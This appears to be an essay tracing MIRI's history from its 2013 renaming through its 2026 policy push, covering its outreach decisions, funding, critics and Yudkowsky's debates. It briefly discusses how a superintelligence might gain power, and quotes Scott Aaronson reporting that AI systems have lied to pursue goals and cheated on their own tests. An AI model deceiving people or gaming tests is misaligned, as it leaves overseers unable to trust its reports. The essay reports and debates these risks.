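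Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, explained that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000 and that the money would help pay for technical research. Earlier that year, in his LessWrong post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, he had told readers that a change within the next year was very unlikely. One reader warned that the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue. Another thought the old name was useful because it attracted clever people who were comfortable with weird ideas.

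The institute became MIRI in January 2013. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it modelled its new name on the bland names of university departments. Muehlhauser's list of names had included "The Center for AI Safety". A different organisation later used that name and published the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Leaving outreach to the universities

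In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI (2013) would put much less effort into reaching the public, because he wasn't sure that more publicity would achieve much and because Bostrom's institute at Oxford (FHI) and the new centre at Cambridge (CSER) were taking up the work with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". He gave the press coverage of CSER in November 2012 as an example.

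MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI, including a problem with machines that rewrite themselves. A cautious machine would require proof that a new version's conclusions are reliable before switching to it. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. A machine that relied only on such proofs could therefore approve only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

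MIRI was giving up on newspaper readers but still wanted the respect of experts, and Muehlhauser chose mathematics partly because academics would take it seriously. He had found that essays on AI strategy got little attention in universities because they were speculative and depended on assumptions that many readers rejected. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of those assumptions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

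About six weeks after the *Independent* printed the scientists' article, Muehlhauser confirmed in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that he would leave most outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, Stuart Russell and a few others. He credited the institutes' success partly to their "university affiliations and impressive advisory boards". He had also heard that AI researchers, after talking to Russell at conferences, were asking what their students could do about the problem, a question MIRI was working to answer.

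In his review of 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had done less outreach, while outreach on its main concerns had "massively increased", mostly through other people. He mentioned Bostrom's book first, then Hawking and Musk, then CSER and FLI, and did not single out the spring article.

### Displacement, delegation or amplification

These events could mean that more prestigious speakers pushed the earlier spokespeople aside (displacement), that the earlier spokespeople chose to hand over the job (delegation), or that they gained from the attention others attracted (amplification).

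Muehlhauser cut outreach a year before the four scientists published anything together, so their article can't have driven MIRI out of the newspapers, where it had never received much coverage anyway. But he made the decision five months after the coverage of CSER, and gave that coverage as a reason. If someone stops competing because a better-placed speaker has arrived, then prestige has displaced them to some extent, even if they are pleased about it. This partial displacement is well supported, and the best evidence for it comes from the singularitarians themselves.

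All of this evidence comes from papers that MIRI wrote for its supporters, and an organisation that depends on donations has a motive to describe a setback as a plan. The April 2013 paper is the most trustworthy, because MIRI wrote it before anyone knew how much attention the subject would get in 2014.

Delegation is the explanation that best fits the papers, though MIRI had no authority over FHI, CSER or Russell, who would probably have spoken in public whatever MIRI did. Muehlhauser himself wrote of coordinating with the other institutes, each doing what it was relatively best at, and added in a note that the real division of labour was messier.

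The singularitarians also remained active. MIRI had stopped competing for headlines, but it was still recruiting. Yudkowsky was still writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online novel in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. According to Muehlhauser, the novel was "surprisingly effective" at drawing people to MIRI's work. MIRI also published *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on AI risk, and hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour.

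There is mixed evidence that the earlier spokespeople benefited when Hawking and Musk made AI risk famous in 2014. MIRI grew from one full-time technical researcher at the start of that year to four by the following spring, but its income hardly changed. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, about 73% of its $1.7 million target and slightly less than in 2013, when the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave about $525,000 at once. Without McCaleb's gifts in both years, donations rose slightly. About $250,000, a fifth of the 2014 total, came from the foundation of Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped to start the Summit. Muehlhauser had decided during the year to put recruiting ahead of fundraising, which may explain part of the shortfall.

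Nate Soares, a researcher who had joined in April 2014, replaced Muehlhauser in June 2015. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, he described a "huge wave of interest" since Bostrom's book and gave FLI much of the credit. He had opportunities with academics and others that Muehlhauser hadn't had a year earlier. He could not tell whether the wave would be "a nice fad while it lasted" or bring billions of dollars into the field.

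Soares also told a questioner that MIRI had sent several potential donors to FHI the year before, because FHI needed the money more. MIRI would hardly have done that if it had felt pushed aside. In another answer he credited MIRI with a "pretty big role" in bringing the problem to the world's attention. That claim is fair if it includes the essays that had won over Tallinn, though it sounds like a boast from an institute that had cut its outreach.

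### Whether the new faces hid an old network

If Tallinn had read Yudkowsky, funded MIRI and then helped found the institutes that Hawking advised, a critic could argue that only the spokespeople had changed. Researchers at Princeton have made this case most carefully, though they studied a later period. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) recounts that in spring 2022 the group began tracing where the ideas and money behind "AI safety" came from, and found closely connected communities. Ahmed argues that the press presents a handful of figures from these communities as if they spoke for far more people than they do.

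The group's paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describes an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members sustain it through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, find the forums, and keep reading them after taking a job at an AI company. Community members now work in companies, universities and policy institutes, so officials who consult all three may hear similar views from each.

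"The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the ideals behind the race to build general AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that supporters of general AI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks instead of one system that is supposed to do everything.

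Nobody hid the links, and anyone interested could have mapped the network quickly in 2014. MIRI announced on its website that it was leaving outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI and Russell. It also published the names of its large donors and the sums they gave or matched, and the four scientists named MIRI in their article.

But few newspaper readers would have tried to trace the connections. They saw Hawking, a centre at Cambridge and a new institute near MIT, and could easily have taken these for separate sources of concern. The biographies printed with the article would not have corrected them. Nobody concealed the network, but the critics are right if they mean that most of the audience couldn't see it. This matters because those readers could not give the voices less weight for being connected.

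The Princeton group's findings fit 2014 only loosely. Much of the money the group describes arrived in 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November. Ahmed also describes the fear as one about advanced AI "hundreds of years from now", which fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he said that summer that there might be five years left. Ahmed acknowledges that a growing number of newcomers have no ties to effective altruism or similar movements, though they still pass through institutions that people in those movements built.

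Gebru and Torres are right that part of the safety movement grew out of a wish to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his partners founded their institute to do so. A reader commenting on Ahmed's essay quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and "helped deepmind get funded". But the charge of evading accountability fits the companies much better than MIRI, which now wants governments to stop those companies' most advanced work. Neither the history of an idea nor Hawking's reputation can settle whether the idea is true.

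The argument returned after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile personal essay, revisits the history of Yudkowsky's community because its "alumni" were now asking for the public's trust. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is milder. It argues that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's "baggage" by building their own institutions outside universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. MIRI had seen that problem in 2013, when it turned to mathematics that outsiders could check.

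### Yudkowsky returns to the press

In December 2020 Soares told MIRI's supporters that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public could try a capable AI for itself.

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all such projects worldwide, indefinitely, and enforce the ban. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. He later gave a TED talk.

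The Spectator printed a debate that July between Yudkowsky and James W. Phillips, a neuroscientist who had advised the British prime minister on science. In Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), *Should we fear AI?*, Yudkowsky put the chance that everyone dies at about 99 per cent if people went ahead with anything like current methods. Phillips brought up the old example of an AI told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make a modern system want paperclips, because its makers grow it instead of designing it, and it ends up with whatever wants its training happens to produce. This fear differs from the one in Russell's story of King Midas, in which the machine does exactly what someone asked.

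Phillips doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine power. Phillips argued that power in an army depends on who trusts whom and who can get into which room, and that a machine would have to experiment in the physical world, where people might catch it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody entrusted early humans with sharp claws either, but they worked out how to forge iron. He didn't expect something much cleverer than people to wait for them to give it power.

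They disagreed most about politics. Phillips thought a shutdown would not happen while China and the United States were barely talking, and preferred a shared public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Yudkowsky wanted an alliance that would allow advanced chips only in licensed, monitored data centres. If North Korea defied it, he said, the alliance might have to bomb a data centre. In his 2008 chapter he had dismissed a ban because a single defector could ruin it. He now thought a ban was the only option with any hope, and he answered his earlier objection by proposing to threaten defectors.

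Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took part in one of the US Senate's private forums on AI in 2023. In a written statement, Bourgon told senators that present systems posed no existential threat, but that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to align it.

MIRI's leaders thought the public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal to this change, and did not credit it to Yudkowsky's article alone. Amplification describes 2023 better than 2014 because this time, when eminent scientists again made the subject respectable, MIRI was trying to take advantage of it.

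### The case against respectability

In 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research, with the objective of persuading the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager reported that several people had advised the staff to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of opinions that politicians consider acceptable, and save up "status and credibility points". MIRI rejected the advice and gave three reasons.

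The manager argued that many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public, so nobody was making the case candidly in public. The manager also argued that audiences were tired of politicians' language and could tell when someone was manipulating them. The manager's most important reason was that legislators tend to compromise. MIRI wanted a law so drastic that legislators would pass it only if they believed their own children would die without it, and a softened message could not convince them of that.

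This is nearly the opposite of Huw Price's plan to give the subject "academic respectability", and of the January 2015 letter, which was worded mildly enough for Yann LeCun to sign. MIRI accepted that people might "discount" or "uninvite" its staff in the short term, but it had less to lose than Cambridge because it had little standing in universities. The third argument also works only if MIRI is right about the danger. If the risk is 5%, a weaker law might be a sensible response, and insisting on a shutdown could lose the votes needed to pass it.

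Readers commenting below the post raised a different objection. They pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had mocked the neural networks that later succeeded, and had underrated computing power. One complained that MIRI never predicted anything that people could check before the catastrophe itself. A defender replied that outcomes can be easier to foresee than the path to them, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Another reader answered that someone who forecasts the climate for 2100 can usually say something about 2040 as well. The objection is especially serious for Yudkowsky, who has no degree or university post and must rely mostly on his record to persuade strangers to trust him.

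Although MIRI chose to be blunt, it did not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. He already had more requests than he had time or energy for, and the manager hoped to find another spokesperson. The staff also still relied partly on prestige. Near the beginning of *The Problem*, MIRI's free introduction to its case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that the three most cited living AI scientists had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, a new member of the team conceded that appeals to emotion have "obvious problems with regards to scientific respectability", but suspected that facts alone would not produce a global response.

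### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" means a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. MIRI's free introduction makes much the same case in five claims: AI won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be the wrong ones, building it would then be lethal, and governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough. The third claim is the premise that the scientists had left out in 2014.

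MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* printed praise for the book from scientists and other academics. Before publication, MIRI's staff had assumed that many scientists took the threat seriously but that few would endorse a book with that title, and *New Endorsements* reported that they had probably been too pessimistic. Like Pearl's praise for Russell, these endorsements were meant to sell a book, but they went to Yudkowsky himself. In 2014, the scientists who agreed with much of his argument had not mentioned him.

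In about 2008, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature", as did most of his colleagues. He later changed his mind. In a blog post with the same title as the book, he wrote that AI had since lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on its own tests, and that companies were racing each other, much as Yudkowsky had warned. He still wasn't sure that a machine's goals would be independent of its intelligence in practice, and he felt that the book must have missed some bottlenecks in its account of self-replicating nanotechnology. But he thought that a reader who accepted only a quarter of the book's argument would want governments to be more cautious.

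Aaronson said that it had taken "empirical reality", plus good writing, to convince him, and did not mention Hawking. But Aaronson is only one person, and a specialist who could judge the argument himself, so newspaper readers may have needed a famous name more than he did. He also suggested that Yudkowsky had helped speed up what he himself feared, by drawing the attention of people like Musk to general AI before DeepMind or OpenAI existed.

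The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and according to MIRI (2025) the *New Yorker* put it on its list of the year's best books so far. The *New York Times* profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025) called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". Journalists had described singularitarians in religious terms since at least 2008, when they were mocking the hope of eternal life. They still used such terms in 2025, although the message was now close to the reverse.

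Yudkowsky's opponents treated him as the main person to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument that a critic can answer, but does have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky". They had an interest in the dispute, because they were writing on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics had told them that its work would destroy the world. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares rather than Russell's book or Hinton's speeches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists had permanently replaced Yudkowsky.

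### MIRI in 2026

MIRI has kept some of its old backers. At the end of 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025), nearly five times what it had raised in 2014. A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, matched the first $1.6 million.

Much of MIRI's work is now political. Its governance team has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers could proceed without risking catastrophe. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists an article in *The Hill*, a US political newspaper, and appearances on Fox News, at a CNBC meeting of chief executives and at Harvard. The only MIRI speakers it names are Soares and Bourgon. The scientists never quite replaced Yudkowsky as a public face of AI risk concern,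 but his own institute has gone some way towards replacing him as its spokesperson.

Soares was also a panelist in a public debate about AI hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Tyson closed the evening by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence. Once again a famous physicist was speaking about AI from outside the field, but this time he backed a policy that MIRI had already been promoting.

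The same update introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI's staff hoped that readers drawn by those subjects would become more willing to hear about the long-term danger. Tallinn had similarly called the other risks CSER worked on "gateway drugs". The usually blunt MIRI had adopted a more tactful method, though it explained openly what it was doing.

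After Coxon resigned that autumn, MIRI (2026) published a statement by Aaron Scher of its governance team, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it. Scher wrote that MIRI had been warning about superintelligence for over two decades and that the danger had "only recently" become known in the policy world. "Only recently" is too strong, since the White House discussed the intelligence explosion in a 2016 report, but hardly any officials had acted on it then.

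In October, Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reported that Soares had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years because he thought he might not live to use it. He is evidently sincere, but he stopped saving around 2016, long before today's systems existed, so his decision reflects what he already believed rather than anything those systems have done.
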